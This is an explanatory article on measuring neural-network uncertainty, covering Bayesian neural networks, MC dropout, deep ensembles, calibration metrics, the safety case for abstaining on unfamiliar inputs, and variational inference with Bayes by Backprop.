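# Bayesian neural networks, dropout and deep ensembles as ways to measure a model's uncertainty

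## What does it mean for a neural network to report its own uncertainty?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Given a new input, such as a photograph, a network trained to sort things into classes returns a probability for each class. Uncertainty estimation in deep learning is the study of whether those probabilities can be trusted and how to get better ones.

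Much of the work uses either Bayesian methods or ensembles. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and its prediction averages over that distribution. Nobody can compute the distribution exactly, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution in its place. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) proposed a shortcut called MC (Monte Carlo) dropout. Many networks already have units switched off at random during training, and MC dropout keeps this switching on at test time and averages several predictions. A deep ensemble is a set of ordinary networks trained from different random starting points, with their predicted probabilities averaged. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared the methods at scale and found that deep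 ensembles did best on heavily distorted photographs. Researchers have argued about the reason ever since.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The softmax function exponentiates each logit, which makes every entry positive, then divides by the total so that the entries sum to one. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities form the predictive distribution for that input, and people usually call the largest one the network's confidence.

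Training a classifier raises the probability it assigns to the correct label of each training example, but does little to constrain its output at very different inputs. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate what can happen there with a two-class problem that has a one-dimensional input and training data confined to one interval. They plot the fitted function before the softmax as a curve, which continues beyond that interval. At a point $x^*$ far from the data, the curve has moved so far that the softmax assigns class 1 a probability of 1. A band around the curve shows the uncertainty in the function's value. Passing the whole band through the softmax, rather than the curve alone, gives a spread of probabilities at $x^*$, which reflects what the data support much more accurately.

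Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that as an input is scaled up, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction. These networks use the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. An input scaled by larger and larger factors eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each logit changes at a constant rate and, except in degenerate cases, one outgrows all the others, so the gap between it and the rest grows without limit. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

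Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly cover real images. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on blurred random noise. The drop was too small to be of much use, because a confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. The size of the problem varies a lot with the data. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of only 0.463 on noise.

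*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The softmax has to divide all of the probability between those two classes. If the bird's features fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, most of the probability goes to "cat" instead of being split evenly, as one might hope.

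### Averaging over weights

The Bayesian remedy is to stop relying on one setting of the weights. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ chosen before looking at any data (a bell curve around zero for each weight is a typical choice). The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the training data $D$ if the weights were $w$. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the prior and the data:

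$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

To predict the output $y$ for an input $x$, one takes the prediction of every weight setting, multiplies it by that setting's posterior probability, and adds up:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This is Bayesian model averaging. Ordinary training amounts to picking a single $w$ and giving it all the weight.

A toy example shows why the averaging could help. Suppose that only two weight settings have any posterior probability, half each, and that both assign 0.95 to "cat" for ordinary photographs of cats. For the bird, one assigns 0.99 to "cat" and the other 0.01. Each is far too confident, but their average is 0.5, while the average for the cats stays at 0.95. This works only if the settings disagree where data are missing. If both had assigned 0.99 to "cat" for the bird, the average would also have been 0.99.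 Whether a method produces useful disagreement therefore has to be tested, even if the method is derived from Bayesian principles.

The integral has no exact solution for a network of any practical size. The denominator $p(D)$ in Bayes' theorem is itself an integral over every possible weight setting. Such integrals have formulas in a simple linear model with Gaussian noise, but not in a network, where the output depends on the weights through many layers of non-linear functions. Brute force is also infeasible, because trying ten values for each of just 100 weights would mean evaluating $10^{100}$ networks, and modern networks have millions of weights or more. Every Bayesian method is therefore an approximation, and much of the dispute is over how much the approximations lose.

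The idea is much older than deep learning. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces it to David MacKay and Radford Neal. In 1992 MacKay worked with the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the best single weight setting. In 1995 Neal drew weights from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows gradients and is accurate but needs a lot of computation. He also showed that a network with random weights and one infinitely wide hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process, a well-understood kind of distribution over functions.

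### Two reasons to be unsure

A probability of one half can reflect two kinds of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Even the best model of a coin toss can only give heads and tails 50% each. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also answer 50% each when asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge about the right model, and further data could reduce it.

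If a system must act immediately on the information it has, it may not matter whether its uncertainty comes from chance or from a lack of knowledge. Bayesians have often argued on these grounds that a single probability is enough. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that, instead of acting at once, a system can often refuse to answer or collect more examples, and collecting more examples is wasted effort if the outcome is as random as a fair coin toss.

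Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, brought the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into work on images. Each seems to correspond naturally to one factor in the predictive integral. In Gawlikowski and colleagues' labelling, $p(y \mid x, w)$ represents aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the spread of outcomes that remains once the weights are fixed, and the posterior $p(w \mid D)$ represents epistemic uncertainty, because it narrows as data come in. On this account, an ordinary network with one fixed $w$ can express ambiguity in the data but not uncertainty about its own weights.

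The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true $p(y \mid x)$ exactly, but that depends on what $x$ contains. Two classes may overlap completely on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is measured, which removes the supposedly irreducible uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also challenges the description of epistemic uncertainty as reducible, by constructing a case where no amount of further data from the same source removes a doubt that one observation of a different kind would settle.

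The experiments depend on distinguishing two kinds of unfamiliar input. Dataset shift is a difference between the training and test distributions. In most of the experiments, it means altered inputs that still belong to one of the known classes, such as a blurred picture of a dog given to the cat-and-dog network. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source and usually belongs to none of the classes, like the bird. Ovadia and colleagues produced shift by rotating handwritten digits and by applying 16 types of distortion to photographs at five strengths each. For OOD inputs, they gave the house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10.

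Under distribution shift, one can still grade a network's answers, because a blurred dog is still a dog. A good network's confidence should fall as its accuracy falls. If the network has no label for birds, no answer is right for a photo of a bird, so one can only check whether its confidence is low.

### How to score a predicted probability

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, averaged over the test examples. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, averaged over classes and examples. Lower is better for both, and both are proper scoring rules, which means that no prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

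NLL and the Brier score differ in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes. Suppose a model for a two-class problem gives the right class a probability of 1 in 100. The NLL for that example is 4.6 and the Brier score is 0.980. If the probability were 1 in 10,000, the NLL would double to 9.2, while the Brier score would rise only to 0.9998. Ovadia and colleagues note both weaknesses, that NLL can overemphasise very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to them. Neither score alone shows whether a model did better because it got more answers right or because its confidence was better calibrated.

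Calibration isolates the honesty. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used as their main yardstick. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

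$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

The ECE depends on where one draws the bins. Suppose 65 of the predictions at 0.6 are right instead. The model is then underconfident there by 0.05, and the ECE is still 0.075. But if all 200 predictions go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.725, so the ECE is only 0.025, because the underconfidence at 0.6 cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

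A worse defect is that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a useless model can get a perfect score. With ten equally common classes, a model that assigns 10% to every class on every input is right 10% of the time at confidence 0.1, so its ECE is zero. A model that puts 0.9 on its chosen class, spreads the rest evenly, and is right 90% of the time also has an ECE of zero. However, the first model has an NLL of 2.30 and the second 0.54. A low ECE therefore means little without also checking the accuracy or a proper score.

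All three measures need labels, which OOD inputs lack. There researchers fall back on predictive entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y=k \mid x)\, \log p(y=k \mid x),$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equal. One hopes to see high values on OOD inputs. But entropy ignores whether the prediction is right, and a model that always answers 10% for everything has the highest possible entropy on the birds and on the cats too. It also cannot distinguish a smudged digit that might be a 3 or an 8 from an input unlike anything in training, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, though formulas exist that try to split it into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

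By these measures, the networks of the 2010s were poorly calibrated even on familiar data. Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, against 4.9% for a small network of 1990s design. Their explanation is that a large network, once it classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL got worse.

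They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits of a trained network by a single number $T$, chosen to minimise the NLL on held-out validation examples. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities but keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted classes and accuracy don't change.

Temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. It takes so little computation that comparisons between models should arguably include it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to remove differences in models' general level of confidence, which can hide real differences in calibration. But the validation examples come from the same source as the training data, so a good fit on them doesn't guarantee good calibration under distribution shift, and the same $T$ applies to both the cat and the bird. Temperature scaling also cannot help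 far from the training data. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem still holds after rescaling, because a gap between logits that grows without limit still does so when divided by a constant.

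## Why was predictive uncertainty put forward as a safety property?

Between 2015 and 2019, several research groups argued that a model that signals when it is unsure is safer than an equally accurate one that does not. They reasoned that models make a disproportionate share of their mistakes on inputs unlike the training data, and that a good measure of uncertainty is high on those inputs. A system that monitors this measure could therefore abstain, act more cautiously or hand the decision to a person before the mistake does any harm.

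In an invented example, a classifier reads 1,000 medical scans, of which 900 resemble its training data and 100 do not. It misreads 2% of the familiar scans and 40% of the unfamiliar ones, which makes 18 + 40 = 58 errors. A doctor then takes over the 125 scans flagged for high uncertainty, 80 of them unfamiliar and 45 familiar. If flagged and unflagged scans within each group have the same error rate, about 25 errors remain among the scans left to the classifier. About 51 would remain if the doctor took 125 scans at random. The extra benefit disappears if the classifier is as confident on unfamiliar scans as on familiar ones.

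### The case made in 2016

*Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal's doctoral thesis (2016), starts with a website that identifies dog breeds from users' photographs. If someone uploads a photograph of a cat, Gal wants the model to still return an answer, but with the added information that the photograph lies outside the data it learned from. When he extrapolates measurements of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, his probabilistic model predicts an unreasonable value, as an ordinary network does, but with a wide band of uncertainty around it. The uncertainty gives whoever uses the prediction a reason to distrust it, though it doesn't correct the mistake.

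The thesis's section on AI safety considers cases where a mistake could endanger someone. An automated cancer detector might make an unreasonable suggestion about an unusual scan and bias even an expert, unless the expert learns that the system is "essentially guessing at random". A car that cannot tell another vehicle from the sky could alert the driver to take over. Gal notes that for critical infrastructure, developers can formally verify a rule-based program before using it, but not a learned one. He suggests treating uncertain outputs as special cases and passing them to a person or to a slower, more elaborate model.

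A few months earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One was dataset shift, which the paper calls distributional shift. The goal was that a model should often perform well on the new distribution, and that it should detect "when it is performing badly", so that it can act conservatively or ask for human input. The second part matters because a model can meet it without solving the unfamiliar problem, by estimating that its own error rate is high.

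Amodei and colleagues worried mainly about silent failures. A classifier might give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody inspects the case. A system controlling a power grid might overload it after wrongly inferring, with high confidence, that a region needs more electricity. Adding a safety check may not help if the check is itself a trained model, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, because it can fail on the same unfamiliar data. As anecdotal evidence, they reported that some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident errors on noisy ones. They proposed training a recogniser on a standard dataset and requiring well-calibrated results, even if not accurate ones, on noisy and accented speech.

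Gal describes his view of AI safety as rather different from the usual one, which he associates with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and systems that exploit flaws in their reward, citing *Concrete Problems* as an example. He seems to overstate the contrast, since the misdiagnosis example in *Concrete Problems* is the kind of supervised error that concerned him. The two works differ more in their remedies. Gal wanted Bayesian approximations for deep networks, while the discussion of distributional shift in *Concrete Problems* is mostly about other statistical tools, such as reweighting the training examples or modelling only the distribution of errors. *Concrete Problems* does suggest investigating networks trained on resampled data.

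Amodei and colleagues were also less sure what a model should do after detecting an unfamiliar input. The natural response is to ask a person, but it may be unclear what to ask when the output is complicated, and there may be no time in an emergency. Methods existed for falling back on a conservative policy, but Amodei and colleagues knew of nobody who had combined these with methods for detecting such inputs.

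Later papers on uncertainty took up the safety motivation. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, cite *Concrete Problems* for the statement that confident mistakes can be "harmful or offensive". Ovadia and colleagues (2019) cite the same paper for the need for robustness under distribution shift, and add that calibrated uncertainty lets a system abstain when its confidence is low. By then the argument was no longer specific to Bayesian methods, because a deep ensemble could in principle also signal when its predictions were uncertain.

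### Uncertainty in a self-driving car

Kendall and Gal motivate their 2017 paper with two real incidents. They open with the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and cite the US road safety agency's report on the Tesla crash. Their other example is an image classifier that labelled two African Americans as gorillas, for which they cite a 2015 news story about Google Photos. In the introduction, they write that high uncertainty on these errors might have allowed better decisions. In the conclusion, they make the stronger claim that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted both incidents.

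Nobody had shown that Kendall and Gal's claim was true. Their experiments used public datasets of street scenes, rooms and outdoor depth measurements, and did not test either of the systems involved. The claim would hold only if a Bayesian version of each system had been uncertain about those particular images and some other component or person had responded in time.

Their own method was slow. One of their networks took 150 milliseconds to process an image, but making 50 predictions with dropout left on often took 50 times as long, or 7.5 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 225 metres in that time. The researchers left real-time estimation of epistemic uncertainty to future work.

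*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, contains the most detailed proposal for cars. Driving software at the time was typically a pipeline in which a perception component identified objects, a prediction component forecast their movements, and a decision component chose how to steer and brake. If the perception component made a mistake, the later components received it with no indication of how uncertain the identification had been. McAllister and colleagues therefore argued that each component should output a probability distribution and accept one as input, so that the decision component can account for possible mistakes by all the earlier ones.

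The paper's hypothetical example is an intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across the vehicle's path. The perception component detects the car but not its flashing indicator or its position in the turning lane. If the component passes on only its best guess, nothing in the prediction component's input indicates a turn. If it instead passes on a probability of 0.2 that the car is signalling, the best guess is still wrong, but the prediction component can compute a significant chance of a turn. The decision component can then slow the vehicle down, because a crash is far worse than a delay of a few seconds. In this example, the system built on best guesses crashes and the Bayesian one does not.

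A perception component may make uncertain predictions about dozens of objects every second and cannot raise an alarm for each. If it passes the uncertainty along the pipeline, the system can ignore it where it makes no difference to the driving. McAllister and colleagues still wanted an alarm for situations in which the car cannot determine what to do and the passenger has to take control.

The paper recommends Bayesian deep learning for every component and dismisses ensembles because their uncertainties "cannot necessarily be combined together in a meaningful way" and may be the wrong type for safety. It tests neither objection. The first is hard to follow, because the paper suggests passing uncertainty through the pipeline as a set of samples, which dropout can generate, and the predictions of an ensemble's members could be passed along in the same way.

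Much of the proposal was a research agenda. McAllister and colleagues knew of no work on feeding uncertain inputs into the prediction of traffic scenes, and they warned that passing many samples would be too slow for limited real-time hardware. They acknowledged that existing Bayesian approximations can underestimate uncertainty. They also asked whether effort should go into better uncertainty estimates or simply into a better model that makes fewer mistakes, a question that applies to the whole safety argument. They thought the two were hard to separate. In 2018 *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* still described reliable uncertainty estimates as a requirement for the eventual adoption of fully autonomous vehicles.

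### A robot that slows down when unsure

A robot that learns to avoid obstacles from experience has to hit some of them first. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) built a system meant to keep those collisions slow and let the robot speed up only where the network's uncertainty had fallen.

The network receives a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and outputs a number $f$. The logistic function $L(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns it into a probability of collision. To measure uncertainty, Kahn and colleagues trained several networks, each on a different random resample of the robot's past experience (a technique called bootstrapping), and also left dropout on when predicting. Repeated predictions then give a spread of values for $f$, from which they computed a deliberately pessimistic probability:

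$$\tilde{P}(\text{collision}) = L\!\left(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f]}\right)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the uncertainty raises the estimated probability of collision. Suppose $f$ has an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 3. The estimate is then 0.02 with $\lambda = 0$ and 0.27 with $\lambda = 1$. They added the uncertainty before applying $L$ because $L$ is nearly flat at its extremes, so widely varying values of $f$ can all give probabilities near zero and hide the disagreement.

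The planner multiplies this probability by a penalty proportional to the square of the speed, then adds a second penalty for failing to do the task, which might be to fly forward at a desired speed. It scores a fixed set of action sequences this way, carries out the first action of the one with the lowest total, and plans again. High uncertainty raises the penalty for moving fast, so the robot slows down without intervention from a person or a separate, hand-designed safety controller.

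In simulation, a small drone had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. With $\lambda = 0$, it got close to that speed by the end of training but had fast collisions along the way. A positive $\lambda$ made the collisions slower, although too large a value also limited the final performance. Since any penalty might make a robot more careful, Kahn and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty estimates mattered by replacing the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the flying worse without making training safer, and a constant of 100 made training much safer but the flying substantially worse. This is good evidence that the estimates carried information about the surroundings, at least in the simulator.

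The results on real robots were more modest. A drone flying around one obstacle had substantially fewer collisions with $\lambda = 2$ than with $\lambda = 0$, especially at higher speeds, but it ended up flying less well. (A human pilot stepped in before imminent crashes, and each intervention counted as a collision.) A one-tenth-scale car had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as fast as without the uncertainty term. Each setting for the car had only two complete runs, so the 13% is a rough figure. The experiments also tested a limited kind of unfamiliarity, in which the robot had little experience of a simple course. Neither robot was trained in one place and then moved somewhere quite different.

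Kahn and colleagues stressed that their method depends strongly on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates. The robot can crash at full speed if the estimates are too low, and it never speeds up if they are too high. They thought overestimated uncertainty might explain the real drone's disappointing final performance.

### Which step does each kind of test examine?

Most later experiments measured one part of the argument at a time. Tests of calibration under dataset shift measure whether confidence falls as far as accuracy does, which matters for deciding when to abstain. If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as asking a person, a system should answer alone only when its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 50, that is, when its confidence is above 0.98. Suppose a network reports 0.99 on blurred scans but is right on only 80% of them. The system will answer every time, and its errors will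 be as bad, on average, as 10 referrals per scan (0.2 × 50).

Researchers test networks on classes that were absent from training to see whether uncertainty can flag inputs for which no available answer is right. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and compared its predictive entropy on digits and on letters. They made the same comparison between dogs and other things with a network trained only on dog breeds.

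They came closest to testing abstention when they mixed the digits and letters, discarded every prediction below a chosen confidence and computed the accuracy of the rest. Every answer to a letter counted as an error. They suggested that, in practice, the discarded cases could go to a person or a simpler model. A system can score high accuracy on the predictions it keeps while discarding nearly all the others, and Ovadia and colleagues also plotted how many predictions remained at each level of confidence. Neither experiment included a person taking over, so neither tested whether a handover would work in the time available.

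Other tests let an algorithm use its uncertainty to choose which actions to try or which examples to have labelled. These tests examine whether the uncertainty reflects a lack of data, which it must do to identify unfamiliar inputs, but a poor choice in them usually wastes effort rather than causing an accident. Comparisons with the exact Bayesian posterior are only indirectly relevant to the safety argument, because a crude approximation might still flag the right inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also point out that even exact Bayesian model averaging does not guarantee robustness under distribution shift when the model's assumptions are wrong.

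## How does variational inference put a distribution over the weights?

Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions over the weights and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In the usual family, each weight has its own Gaussian, independent of the others, which is called the mean-field assumption. A network with a million weights has two million numbers to train, a mean and a spread for each weight. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, showed how to train them with nearly the same methods as an ordinary network. They called their algorithm Bayes by Backprop, after backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how the loss changes with each weight.

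### A cost that avoids the impossible integral

Let $q(w \mid \theta)$ be the simple distribution, where $\theta$ contains all the means and spreads. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures its mismatch with the posterior by drawing weights from $q$ and averaging the log ratio of the two densities:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,P(w \mid D)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log q(w \mid \theta) - \log P(w \mid D)\bigr]$$

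Bayes' theorem lets one substitute $P(D \mid w)P(w)/P(D)$ for the unknown posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,P(w \mid D)] = \mathrm{KL}[q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,P(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log P(D \mid w)] + \log P(D)$$

The intractable $P(D)$ now appears only in the last term, which does not depend on $\theta$. One can therefore ignore it and minimise the rest:

$$\mathcal{F}(D, \theta) = \mathrm{KL}[q(w \mid \theta)\,\|\,P(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log P(D \mid w)]$$

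The KL term penalises complexity by growing as $q$ moves away from the prior. The other term is the negative log-likelihood of the training data, averaged over weights drawn from $q$. Minimising only the likelihood term would tend to shrink each Gaussian to a point, which gives an ordinary network, while minimising only the KL term would return every weight's distribution to the prior.

The idea came from data compression. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined a sender who transmits a network's weights and its errors to a receiver who already has the inputs. Noisy weights take fewer bits to send than precise ones but cause larger errors. They showed that the net number of bits needed to send a noisy weight equals the KL divergence between its distribution and the prior. With a prior of mean 0 and standard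 deviation 1, a weight with mean 0.5 takes 3.8 bits if its standard deviation is 0.049, but only 0.6 bits if it is 0.5.

Hinton and van Camp gave each weight a mean and a variance, but they could compute the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) replaced the exact calculation with random sampling, so the method could be used on most networks. Blundell and colleagues kept the objective function and the sampling, but made Graves's gradients unbiased, meaning correct on average, and allowed priors that are not Gaussian.

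### One weight, step by step

Training needs to know how the cost changes with each mean and spread, but one cannot differentiate through a random draw. Blundell and colleagues therefore draw the randomness separately, as a number $\epsilon$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compute the weight from it:

$$w = \mu + \log(1 + \exp(\rho)) \cdot \epsilon$$

The factor $\log(1 + \exp(\rho))$ is the standard deviation $\sigma$. It is positive for every value of $\rho$, so training can adjust $\rho$ without constraint. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\rho = -3$, $\sigma$ is about 0.049. A draw of $\epsilon = 1$ gives $w \approx 0.549$ and a draw of $-1$ gives $w \approx 0.451$.

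The cost for one draw is $f(w, \theta) = \log q(w \mid \theta) - \log P(w) - \log P(D \mid w)$, and its two gradients are

$$\Delta_\mu = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}, \qquad \Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1 + \exp(-\rho)} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}$$

Both gradients use $\partial f / \partial w$, and backpropagation computes the part of it that is hard to calculate. The factor $\epsilon/(1+\exp(-\rho))$ is the rate at which $w$ changes with $\rho$. The algorithm then subtracts a small multiple of each gradient from the matching parameter, $\mu$ or $\rho$, and draws a new sample.

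If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, several terms cancel. Let $g$ be the slope of the data cost at the sampled weight. The gradients become

$$\Delta_\mu = w + g, \qquad \Delta_\rho = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\rho)}\left[\epsilon\,(w + g) - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right]$$

Suppose $g = 2$ in the example with $\epsilon = 1$. Then $\Delta_\mu$ is 2.55 and $\Delta_\rho$ is 0.0474 × (2.55 − 20.6), or about −0.86. With a learning rate of 0.001, the update lowers $\mu$ to 0.4975 and raises $\rho$ to −2.9991, so the weight's distribution moves left and widens slightly.

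The $-1/\sigma$ term always widens the distribution. The data narrow it if the fit gets worse on both sides of the mean, because $g$ then tends to have the same sign as $\epsilon$. On average the two effects balance at $\sigma^2 = 1/(h + 1)$, where $h$ is the curvature of the data cost with respect to the weight. A weight that the data determine precisely gets a small spread, and a weight that has no effect on the fit keeps the prior's spread of 1.

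To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights and averages their predicted probabilities.

### The prior and the minibatches

Blundell and colleagues got their best results with a scale-mixture prior, which adds two Gaussians centred on zero:

$$P(w) = \prod_j \Bigl[\pi\, \mathcal{N}(w_j \mid 0, \sigma_1^2) + (1-\pi)\, \mathcal{N}(w_j \mid 0, \sigma_2^2)\Bigr]$$

They tried values of $\sigma_1$ from 0.14 to 1 and of $\sigma_2$ from 0.0003 to 0.0025. The narrow Gaussian pulls most weights toward zero, while the wide one reduces the penalty on a few large weights. The KL divergence from such a mixture has no simple formula, but the algorithm doesn't need one because it estimates the complexity term from the same sampled weights as the data term.

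Hinton and van Camp proposed a mixture prior that adapts during training, but Blundell and colleagues found that adapting the prior gave worse results. Their explanation is that a prior has few parameters, so it can quickly fit the poor initial weights, and the training loss then penalizes moving away from them.

Networks train on small batches of data, so the complexity cost has to be split across the $M$ batches in each pass through the data. Graves had given each batch an equal share, $1/M$. Blundell and colleagues gave batch $i$ a share of $2^{M-i}/(2^M - 1)$, which for four batches means 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so the prior dominates the first few batches and the data dominate the rest. With hundreds of batches, the first ten carry 99.9% of the cost.

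### Handwritten digits and a noisy curve

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and networks with two hidden layers. Blundell and colleagues trained on 50,000 images, used another 10,000 to choose settings, and measured the error rate on 10,000 test images. They compared Bayes by Backprop with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with dropout used in the ordinary way, to prevent overfitting.

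| Method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| SGD with dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, one-Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

In the largest network, dropout and the mixture prior differ by four images out of 10,000, so they are effectively tied, though each step of Bayes by Backprop took about twice as long. With the one-Gaussian prior, Bayes by Backprop did no better than SGD. The gain in accuracy therefore came from the choice of prior at least as much as from having a distribution over the weights.

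The learned spreads did contain information. Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights of a trained network by $|\mu|/\sigma$ and set those with the lowest ratios to zero. Removing 75% of the weights left the error at 1.24%, and removing 95% raised it only to 1.29%. Graves had removed at most 11% of the weights, in a network 20 times smaller.

None of these figures measures uncertainty. The evidence for that was a small regression problem. Blundell and colleagues added random noise $\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 0.02)$ to each input $x$ and computed the output from the noisy value $u = x + \epsilon$, as a rising line with two waves on it:

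$$y = u + 0.3\,\bigl[\sin(2\pi u) + \sin(4\pi u)\bigr]$$

Where there were no data, an ordinary network reduced its predicted variance to zero and committed itself to one curve, while the interquartile range of Bayes by Backprop widened. Blundell and colleagues published this as a plot, without scores. (They also tested whether the sampled weights help an agent explore.)

### Less noisy gradients

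Each gradient depends on a random draw of the weights, and this noise slows training. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, blamed it for the limited success of variational methods on neural networks. Drawing separate weights for every example takes too much memory and computation, so all the examples in a batch usually share one draw. An unusual draw then distorts all their gradients in the same direction, and averaging over the batch doesn't remove the distortion. Kingma and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling the inputs to each unit instead of the weights. Their exact method works only in fully connected layers, where no two connections share a weight.

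*Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that also works for convolutional and recurrent networks. It draws one set of deviations from the mean and randomly flips their signs for each example. In the example above, the weight would be 0.549 for some images and 0.451 for others. A Gaussian is symmetric about its mean, so flipping the signs does not change the distribution of each weight, and the gradients remain correct on average. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the method stores only two lists of a thousand random signs per example and multiplies them to get the signs for all million weights.

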